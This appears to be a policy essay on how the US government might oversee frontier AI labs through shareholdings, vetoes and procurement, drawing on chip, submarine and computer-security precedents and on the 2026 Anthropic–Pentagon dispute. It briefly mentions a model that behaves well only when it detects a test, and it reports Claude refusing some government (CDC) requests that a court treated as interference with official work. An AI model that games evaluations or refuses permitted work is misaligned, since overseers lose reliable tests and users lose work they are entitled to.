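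Sanders wants both money and control. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies* reports that Sanders also wants the government to have as many board seats as the other owners. With half the votes, the commission could block almost any decision but could not pass its own plan if the other shareholders opposed it.

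The bill had no official cosponsors in June and had not become law by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### How a seat or a veto could improve safety

A director could learn about dangerous test results, an early launch date or a security breach before the public did. This would make the state more likely to detect a breach, especially with models that only a lab's employees use.

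But directors rely on managers to keep them informed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. American directors also owe loyalty to the company and usually have to keep its secrets, so a government director might be unable to pass a worrying test result to a safety agency unless the company's charter allowed it. Terms like Intel's would give the state neither a director nor special access to information.

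A veto mainly shifts the burden of acting from the state to the lab. Officials who want to stop a release normally need a legal power and a reason that will stand up in court. Under a golden share, the lab would need their consent first, so it could not go ahead while they were still deciding. A charter could require consent before a lab publishes a model's weights, releases a model that outside testers have not examined, or lets its own staff use a model above a certain level of ability. However, a veto cannot make a lab do good safety research.

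A reader of *Soft Nationalization* doubted that ownership would add much to the government's other powers. Events in 2026 support this view. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners under pressure from the administration. The stake was still only an idea at the time. There is no public evidence that any state shareholding has changed how an AI lab tests its models or when it releases them.

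### When the supervisor owns shares

A shareholder gains when a company grows, and releasing a model early may help the company grow. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion lab would be worth $60 billion to the government, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. A president whose government held that stake would have a financial reason to approve the release of a model whose safety was in doubt.

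In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders extend the argument. They expect a government that owns AI stocks to clear away regulations, suppress competition and promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. Lutnick's efforts for Intel fit the prediction about chip sales. Patterson and Mallaby recount that after the government bought its Intel shares, he called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel's chips.

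The purely financial part of this objection depends on the size of the stake, because the government already profits from successful companies through taxes. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%. If t is the tax rate and s is the government's stake, its share of each extra dollar of taxable profit is

t + (1 − t) × s

With no stake, the government gets 21 cents of each dollar of profit through corporate tax. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would raise this only slightly, to about 25 cents, while the 50% stake in the Sanders plan would nearly triple it, to about 60 cents. The political effect of even a small stake could be larger. A share price falls within minutes of a delayed release, and if the shares were held in children's savings accounts, millions of parents would see the loss.

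Conflicts of interest can also arise without any shares. Japan's industry ministry both promoted and supervised nuclear power, and it regulated the utilities leniently even though it didn't own them. In summer 2026 Altman discussed both the stake and the release of GPT-5.6 with Lutnick and Bessent. No public evidence shows that one discussion influenced the other, but assigning them to different officials would have removed the doubt.

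The Norwegian state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that Norway's oil holdings have held back its climate policy, but since 2004 a separate authority has supervised offshore safety and has repeatedly ordered Equinor to fix problems. A state can therefore supervise a company it mostly owns, if separate bodies handle ownership and supervision.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries that officials who own AI companies will use them to control what people read and think. This is hard to dismiss because the best-documented purpose of China's 1% holdings is to control content. The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that even minority state ownership leads to stagnation and favoritism. Stagnation would hurt the economy, but a slower-moving lab would not necessarily be less safe.

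### Separating the profits from the veto

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes several safeguards. An independent public fund would hold the shares, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any director would have a narrow financial task. The company would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, and no preference in government purchasing.

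These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would also remove the means of improving safety. A fund without votes cannot block a release, and a director with a purely financial task has no reason to ask about jailbreaks. Kalash accepts this and wants independent regulators and courts to enforce safety rules instead. A passive stake would still share wealth, but a tax could do that without making the government an owner.

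A government that wanted the veto without the profits could copy the form of US Steel's golden share, which pays nothing and so gives its holder no financial reason to hurry. An independent safety agency with a published list of grounds for refusal would be a safer holder than a president. A president can use a veto to keep a popular plant open before an election, and could just as easily withhold consent from a lab over a political quarrel or approve a risky model to get ahead of China. The government would also need the lab's agreement. US Steel accepted its golden share because Nippon Steel could not complete the takeover without the president's approval, and a lab that raises its money from private investors has no comparable deal that needs the government's approval.

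## What US defense purchasing has and has not changed in industry

A lab needs the government's approval to sell to the government, though not to raise money. Officials can therefore use procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, to set conditions without passing a law or owning the lab.

Suppose the Navy needs a valve for a submarine. It specifies the pressure the valve must withstand and tests samples before letting a company compete for the order. Inspectors visit the factory to check the steel and the welds. The Navy withholds part of the payment until the valve passes a final test. If a company fakes a result, the government can bar it from federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

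In the inequality d × p × L > C, L is the value of this sale and any later ones. The buyer raises d, the chance of detection, by inspecting before it pays. This also raises p, the chance that it acts on a failure, because a company whose valve fails inspection gets no money unless officials overlook the failure. The buyer can also cover C, the cost of complying, by paying a higher price. But a company that doesn't need the sale can decline it.

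### Chips for missiles and the Moon

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959. According to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*, the first circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced, so few civilian customers wanted them. Missile and spacecraft designers did, because they needed small, low-power parts. In 1961 a demonstration computer for the Air Force used 587 integrated circuits to do the work of 8,500 conventional components.

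In FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018), the analyst Anna Slomovic credits two government purchases with bringing integrated circuits into large-scale production. NASA chose the circuits for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 circuits and was the largest user through 1965, according to the Computer History Museum. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that the Minuteman II contractor bought $16 million worth in 1965. That was about a fifth of all shipments that year.

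The shipment figures below come from History of Computer Communications, an online history, and the average prices from the economist John Tilton.

| Year | Total shipments | Sold to the government | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | $4m | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16m | $15m | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41m | $35m | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79m | $57m | 72% | $8.33 |
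| 1966 | $148m | $78m | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228m | $98m | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312m | $115m | 37% | $2.33 |

Electronics World put the military share for 1964 lower, at about 65%, but it seems to have averaged individual companies' percentages, which would give small civilian suppliers as much weight as large military ones.

Most of the price drop came while the government was the main customer. Its orders gave manufacturers experience with large-scale production, which helped them make fewer defective circuits. Competition also pushed prices down, as when Fairchild cut its prices sharply in 1964 to win civilian customers. The table can't show how fast prices would have fallen without the government, but it is hard to name another buyer that would have paid $50 for a circuit in 1962.

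The evidence that purchasing changed how companies worked is clearer for reliability. NASA relied on engineers at MIT, who designed the Apollo computer, to judge its circuits. RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* quotes their worry that chipmakers kept changing their processes, sometimes by accident, which made circuit quality uncertain. The engineers built the computer's logic from a single type of circuit, so that suppliers had long production runs and any defect showed up many times. They ran the circuits under stress to make weak ones fail early, and rejected whole lots when too many failed.

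In 1968 the Defense Department issued a general standard for testing chips, MIL-STD-883. Testers heat and cool a chip, spin it in a centrifuge, check its case for leaks and run it for about a week at 125°C. Chipmakers sold the parts that passed as a separate military grade, at much higher prices. Chipmakers would have had little reason to test parts for civilian radios this way, so the military's requirements probably changed their conduct.

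The government's influence then declined even though it kept buying more. Its purchases rose almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but civilian purchases grew from nothing to $197 million, and chipmakers increasingly designed for computer makers. In the 1980s the Pentagon spent roughly $1 billion on a program to develop very fast circuits for weapons, partly to regain some influence over the industry's direction. Civilian demand kept growing faster than military demand, and several large chipmakers, including Motorola and Intel, dropped their military product lines in the 1990s.

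In a memorandum on June 29, 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry ordered the armed services to specify what a product had to do rather than how to make it, and to use commercial standards where possible. Officials now needed a waiver to use a detailed military specification. Perry hoped to buy more cheaply and to gain access to commercial technology that had overtaken the military's own. The department dropped the waiver rule in 2005, and makers of satellites and weapons still use MIL-STD-883. But for most electronics, the Pentagon had begun adopting the industry's standards instead of setting them.

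### Submarines after the loss of Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard. Seventeen of the dead were civilians (Eccles, 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*). Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater. The reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the ship to the surface.

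The shipyard had received a warning. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the yard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new method at the time, and only as far as it could without delaying the ship. It found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were like the sample, the ship had about

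0.14 × 3,000 = 420 substandard joints.

The Navy itself owned this yard, at Portsmouth, so government ownership had not stopped the schedule from taking priority over the tests.

In June 1963 the Navy launched SUBSAFE, a submarine quality program. NAVSEA, the Navy command that oversees shipbuilding, describes it as giving "maximum reasonable assurance" that a hull stays watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding. The program excludes weapons, sonar and anything else unrelated to these two aims. According to NAVSEA, the Navy spent the next decade working out the program's methods and issued a requirements manual in 1974.

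To certify a part, the Navy needs evidence that others can check, such as a measurement, a test result or a record of who made a weld and with what material. A worker's assurance does not count. NAVSEA notes that these records must be kept for the life of the submarine. A repair crew that later opens a certified pipe must document the work and retest the pipe. Auditors inspect both the submarine and the shipyards, and a submarine may not dive to its full depth until it is certified.

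The Navy also divided the authority to approve exceptions to the rules. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule but may choose only among options that a separate group of engineers has judged technically acceptable, so the manager cannot accept a doubtful joint to save a month. A third office checks that the yard has done what the engineers required. Either the engineers or the third office can hold up the certificate.

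The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Early submarines were much more dangerous, so the years after the Second World War are a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines between 1945 and 1963, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026:

63 years × 3 losses ÷ 18 years = 10.5

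The fleet has shrunk and submarines have improved in other ways, so the program cannot account for the whole difference. Still, it made shipyards do costly work that the Portsmouth yard had skipped under time pressure, and no certified submarine has sunk.

Suppliers did not always comply. From 1985 to 2017, the head metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. A colleague noticed the suspicious numbers in 2017. No hull is known to have failed because of the steel, but the Navy spent millions of dollars checking the affected submarines. The Navy had left these tests to the foundry, so its paper records were only as reliable as the foundry's own testing.

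### The Orange Book

By the 1970s the Pentagon wanted computers that users with different security clearances could share without seeing one another's secrets. It first paid contractors to develop special systems, then decided to rate commercial ones. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a history of the rating criteria, which were nicknamed for the color of their cover. A computer security center within the National Security Agency (NSA) published the criteria in August 1983, and they became a Defense Department standard in 1985.

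The lowest rating, D, meant a system offered minimal protection. Each higher rating added requirements to those below it. The last column is the sum of Lipner's yearly counts, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of who did what | 32 |
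| B1 | Secrecy labels on files, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A more structured design and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyze fully | 5 |
| A1 | A formal mathematical specification of the design | 4 |

A company submitted its product to a team of evaluators from the government and its research centers, who decided whether it met the requirements of a class. Disputes began quickly. IBM expected a C2 rating for its RACF security software, which an early draft had used as an example of that class. In 1984 the evaluators gave it C1, apparently because a new file could still contain data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the system too much.

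Later disputes were about the wording of the criteria. The people who wrote them had worked together for years and shared an understanding of terms such as "named objects," but the evaluators had to apply the text without that shared understanding. Evaluators and companies argued over what the terms meant in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." Evaluators also asked for detailed design documents even at the lower levels, and companies hired people to write documents that their programmers never used.

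The center's staff believed that companies would start at C2, add secrecy labels to reach B1, and then build highly secure systems because government and commercial customers would want them. However, the purchasing policy issued in 1987 under the slogan "C2 by '92" required only a C2 rating for systems at agencies that handled national security information. The center had promised a market for the highly secure systems without getting any agency to commit to buying them.

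Customers had practical reasons to avoid these systems. Navy researchers found that a message system built on the strict secrecy rules was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems usable by exempting some programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the security guarantee. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Computer Security and the U.S. Military*, add that designers could not in practice remove all covert channels, which are hidden paths by which one program can leak information to another. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, notes that the ratings applied to standalone computers, while offices were connecting theirs to networks.

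The policy worked better at the lower rating levels. Most major companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and individual logins and audit records are now common. Lipner leaves open whether the companies would have added these features anyway. The ratings were also a poor measure of resistance to attack. When independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones.

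### Digital's security kernel

Digital Equipment, one of the largest American computer makers, tried to reach A1 with a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a small program that divided one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own ordinary operating system, so customers could keep using familiar software. One virtual machine could hold Secret data and another Top Secret data, and the kernel controlled what passed between them. It ran well enough for its developers to program on it.

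Digital canceled the project in 1990 because it saw too small a market. Lipner, who worked on secure systems at Digital, knew the project from the inside. By then the company had spent most of a decade on it, but money already spent should not affect such a decision. A company should finish a product if

n × m > R

where n is the number of systems it expects to sell, m is the extra profit on each, and R is the cost still to come. To take invented numbers, suppose Digital needed another $12 million to complete the evaluation, support customers and adapt the kernel to new VAX models. If each sale brought in $40,000 of extra profit, it had to sell

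$12,000,000 ÷ $40,000 = 300 systems.

The government could have changed the result by ordering 300 systems in advance or by paying part of R. Its purchasing policy did neither, since a cheaper C2 system satisfied the requirement. American export controls on highly rated systems also made foreign sales harder, so one part of the government was reducing the market that another part was counting on. Digital came close to meeting the standard but found too few buyers.

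### Checking contractors' networks

Weapons makers and their suppliers keep sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings and test data, on their own networks. Since the late 2010s the Defense Department has required contractors that hold this information to meet 110 security requirements. For years it mostly relied on the companies' own statements that they complied.

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found deficiencies in basics such as using strong passwords and fixing known weaknesses at the nine contractors it assessed. Inside Defense's *Audit finds DOD agencies failed check adequacy contractor cybersecurity* reports that the military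 services had no process for verifying whether contractors complied.

The score a company reported for itself could be far too high. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in 2021 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant put the figure at −142 the next year, but the company corrected its report only in 2023, after it had received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud case. False reports carried legal penalties, but officials rarely had a way to detect them.

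The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to raise the chance of catching contractors that break its cybersecurity rules. After companies complained about cost and complexity, the department announced a simpler version in 2021. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, describes three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves each year. Most companies with sensitive defense information need an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors examine those with the most critical information. A company cannot win a contract without the CMMC status it requires.

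The rules took effect on November 10, 2025, starting with self-assessments, and most outside certification was to begin a year later. There were few people to do it. The department expected 118,290 companies to need an outside assessment, according to JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here*, and GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025. With a three-year cycle, each would have had to complete more than one assessment a week, even working alone:

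118,290 ÷ 3 years ÷ 633 assessors ≈ 62 a year

The department could waive the requirement where assessors were scarce, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would defeat the program's purpose.

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended outside certification, four months before it was due to start. The department kept self-assessments and some government-led assessments. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who called the costs "prohibitive" and said the rules were driving small businesses away. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate of up to $593,800 per small firm. The department's estimates for an assessment ran from $4,042 to $117,768.

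Part of the gap probably exists because the estimates count different things. The department left out the cost of the security measures themselves, because companies were already supposed to have them. If a large part of the $593,800 would go toward meeting existing requirements, the high figure is also a sign that many firms had not met them.

The department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors who would save money had a clear reason to support it. In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

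The certification rule may have had some effect even though most of it never came into force. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had the certificate or were still working toward it. But Redspin, which ran the survey, sells certification assessments, and companies that had invested in certification were probably more likely to respond. According to ExecutiveGov, in an earlier survey by CyberSheath, another compliance company, 69% of contractors claimed to comply based on their own assessments, but only 30% had been through an outside check.

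CMMC's penalty was stronger than that of most levers, since a company could lose all its defense work. But the Defense Department depends on roughly 200,000 companies, about three-quarters of them small, and it could not exclude many of them without running short of parts. Officials postponed enforcement when they saw that they might lose suppliers.

### How frontier labs compare

The cases differ on four conditions that help explain the results.

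| Case | Government's share of sales | Who judged quality | How failure showed | Who paid for the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1962–65 | 72–100% | The buyer's engineers | Circuits failed in tests | NASA and the Air Force |
| Submarines | 100% | Navy engineers, with some tests by suppliers | Leaks, or the loss of a ship | The Navy |
| Highly rated operating systems | Most of a very small market | Government evaluators | Leaks that could go unnoticed | Mostly the sellers |
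| Contractors' networks | From a little to nearly all | Mostly the contractors | Thefts that could go unnoticed | Mostly the contractors |
| Frontier labs, 2026 | Probably small | The labs, with some government testing | Often visible in public models, rarely in internal ones | Mostly the labs |

The labs look least like the early chipmakers in their dependence on government sales. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. In mid-2025 the Pentagon had awarded each of them a contract worth up to $200 million, OpenAI's in June and Anthropic's in July. Even if both had received the full amount in a single year, it would have come to

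$0.4 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.4%

of that revenue. To match its 37% share of the chip market in 1968, when its influence was already fading, the government would have to buy about $37 billion worth of the two labs' products a year. Exclusion could cost a lab more than its own contract if it also covered defense contractors, a threat the Pentagon made in its dispute with Anthropic.

A large share of sales is not enough, though. Many contractors under CMMC depended heavily on the Pentagon, and the department was still unwilling to enforce the rule. A large share is also not always necessary, since C2 features spread through a computer market that was mostly civilian.

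The government has people at CAISI and in its intelligence agencies who can test AI models. But outside testers usually see a model late in its development, whereas the Navy's engineers can follow a submarine part from the steel to the sea trial. To follow a model that closely, testers would need access to training records and earlier versions. The Tacoma foundry case shows why they should also repeat some of the lab's tests.

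AI model failures fall between submarine and network failures in how visible they are. Jailbreaks of a public model soon become known, but users would not notice stolen weights or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. To address these hidden risks, a buyer would have to pay for the precaution itself, as the Navy does when it buys a weld together with its records.

The Pentagon is probably unwilling to pay for safety at present. The Department of War's notice suspending CMMC cited directives that put "speed to capability" first. A customer that wants the newest model quickly is unlikely to accept two more months of testing, even at no extra charge.

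The cost of a requirement also affects who benefits from it. C2 was cheap enough for companies to build into the systems they sold to everyone. The strictest chip tests led to a separate military grade, and Digital developed a product to meet A1 but never sold it. A lab would probably respond similarly. It might keep better records or add a jailbreak test for all its customers, but meet an expensive demand with a separate version for the government, leaving the public release unchanged. Neither response would affect the models that only the lab's own employees use, unless the contract covered those too.

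## Military contracts with AI labs and the dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic makes Claude Gov, a separate version of its Claude models, for US national security agencies, with looser terms of use than the commercial version. In early 2026 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept two limits, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defense contractors.

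### The 2025 agreements and "any lawful use"

In mid-2025, the Pentagon contracted with OpenAI and Anthropic to develop military uses of their models. Its AI office made similar agreements with Google and with xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX. Each of the four agreements was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's ran for two years.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a Pentagon security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

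Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It could not see the military's prompts, so it had almost no chance of detecting a breach, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had it. The limits therefore worked only as far as officials chose to honor the contract.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

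The word "lawful" allows a wide range of uses. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change that policy itself. Federal agencies have also bought Americans' location data and other personal records from brokers, without the warrant they might need to collect the same data themselves. A model that can combine millions of these records into profiles makes this practice far more powerful without any change in the law.

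### Two limits and a deadline

Starting in December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

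Michael had practical objections. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on December 4 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He argued that a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation, which Michael took as a sign that the company might object to lawful missions. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

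Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier's product as a danger to government systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

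Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

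Agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. But the government still wanted products from the company it was punishing. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the latest contract draft. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun to use it, according to news reports.

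### Two laws and two courts

Such designations usually fall on companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth relied on two laws at once, and Anthropic had to go to a different court for each.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
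| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), the only court allowed to review it |
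| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all of these measures while the case went on, though the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges' view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm." The judges weighed that against having a court manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

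In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had justified the designation in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and the government dropped most of this argument. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust, which Michael had based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. In her view, an open disagreement over contract terms did not make a supplier an adversary likely to commit sabotage.

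Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin replied that companies had to take the order literally because the department could quietly stop giving contracts to those that ignored it.

Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the designation under Section 4713. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once blocked requests from government users, so the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work as needed. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to mean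 skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the split, because a company can "manipulate" its own product in this broad sense without being an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about the Constitution. Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the Pentagon gave the company prompt notice and a fair opportunity to object. Lin held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic criticized it in public, and that nothing was urgent enough to justify acting before the company could respond.

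The refusal and the public criticism came in the same week, so the timing does not show which one prompted the response. Lin's reading better explains the scale of that response, because a buyer that only needs a different contract term has no reason to forbid its other suppliers from dealing with the company at all. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation, and a contract dispute is a more plausible motive for that.

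The two courts also differed over Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin gave the refusals little weight because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had promptly worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority took such refusals as evidence that built-in restrictions can interfere with official work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Rao's concern is reasonable, but it applies to every lab's models, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

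Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms even though the records of Congress point to a narrower purpose.

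Neither ruling cancels the other. As MeriTalk explained after the April decision, the remaining label keeps contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, but it does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude or contractors from using it in unrelated business. Even so, lawyers have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

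On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public in early December. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold while the D.C. Circuit panel considered its case.

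### What refusal could cost

Losing the contract would barely have hurt Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026.

The designation and the order to contractors threatened much more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion, the least this could mean, is 20 times the contract's yearly value. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract had switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

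Anthropic made these predictions while seeking a court's protection, so it had a reason to make them high. The March injunction came before anyone could see the full effect. Anthropic completed its record stock market listing in November, so the exclusion that remained did not cripple it.

In the inequality d × p × L > C, d was 1 because Anthropic refused openly, and Hegseth's deadline made p high. L had grown from a small contract to several billion dollars, and the company still refused. Either it expected the courts to reduce the penalty, or it valued the two limits more than the money. Anthropic said that giving them up would erode its founding purpose. If it had given in, it might also have lost employees and customers who had chosen it for its caution.

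The government also weakened its own threat. In the San Francisco case, its lawyers said that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. If q is the chance that the state punishes a firm that has complied, then with d at 1, a firm gains by complying only when

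(p − q) × L > C

Suppose a refusal brings a $5 billion penalty with a probability of 80%, and compliance costs $2 billion. If compliance guarantees safety, it avoids an expected loss of $4 billion and is worth the cost. If the firm still faces a 50% chance of punishment, compliance avoids only

(0.8 − 0.5) × $5 billion = $1.5 billion,

and refusing becomes cheaper. Anthropic could not have known in February what the lawyers would later argue, but other suppliers can now take it into account.

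### What the other labs signed

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement hours after Hegseth's post and later published some of the terms. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed an agreement too.

| Lab | Permitted use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
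| Anthropic's offer | Most lawful uses | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance | Model may not direct weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Not intended" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | "Not intended" for such weapons without appropriate human oversight |
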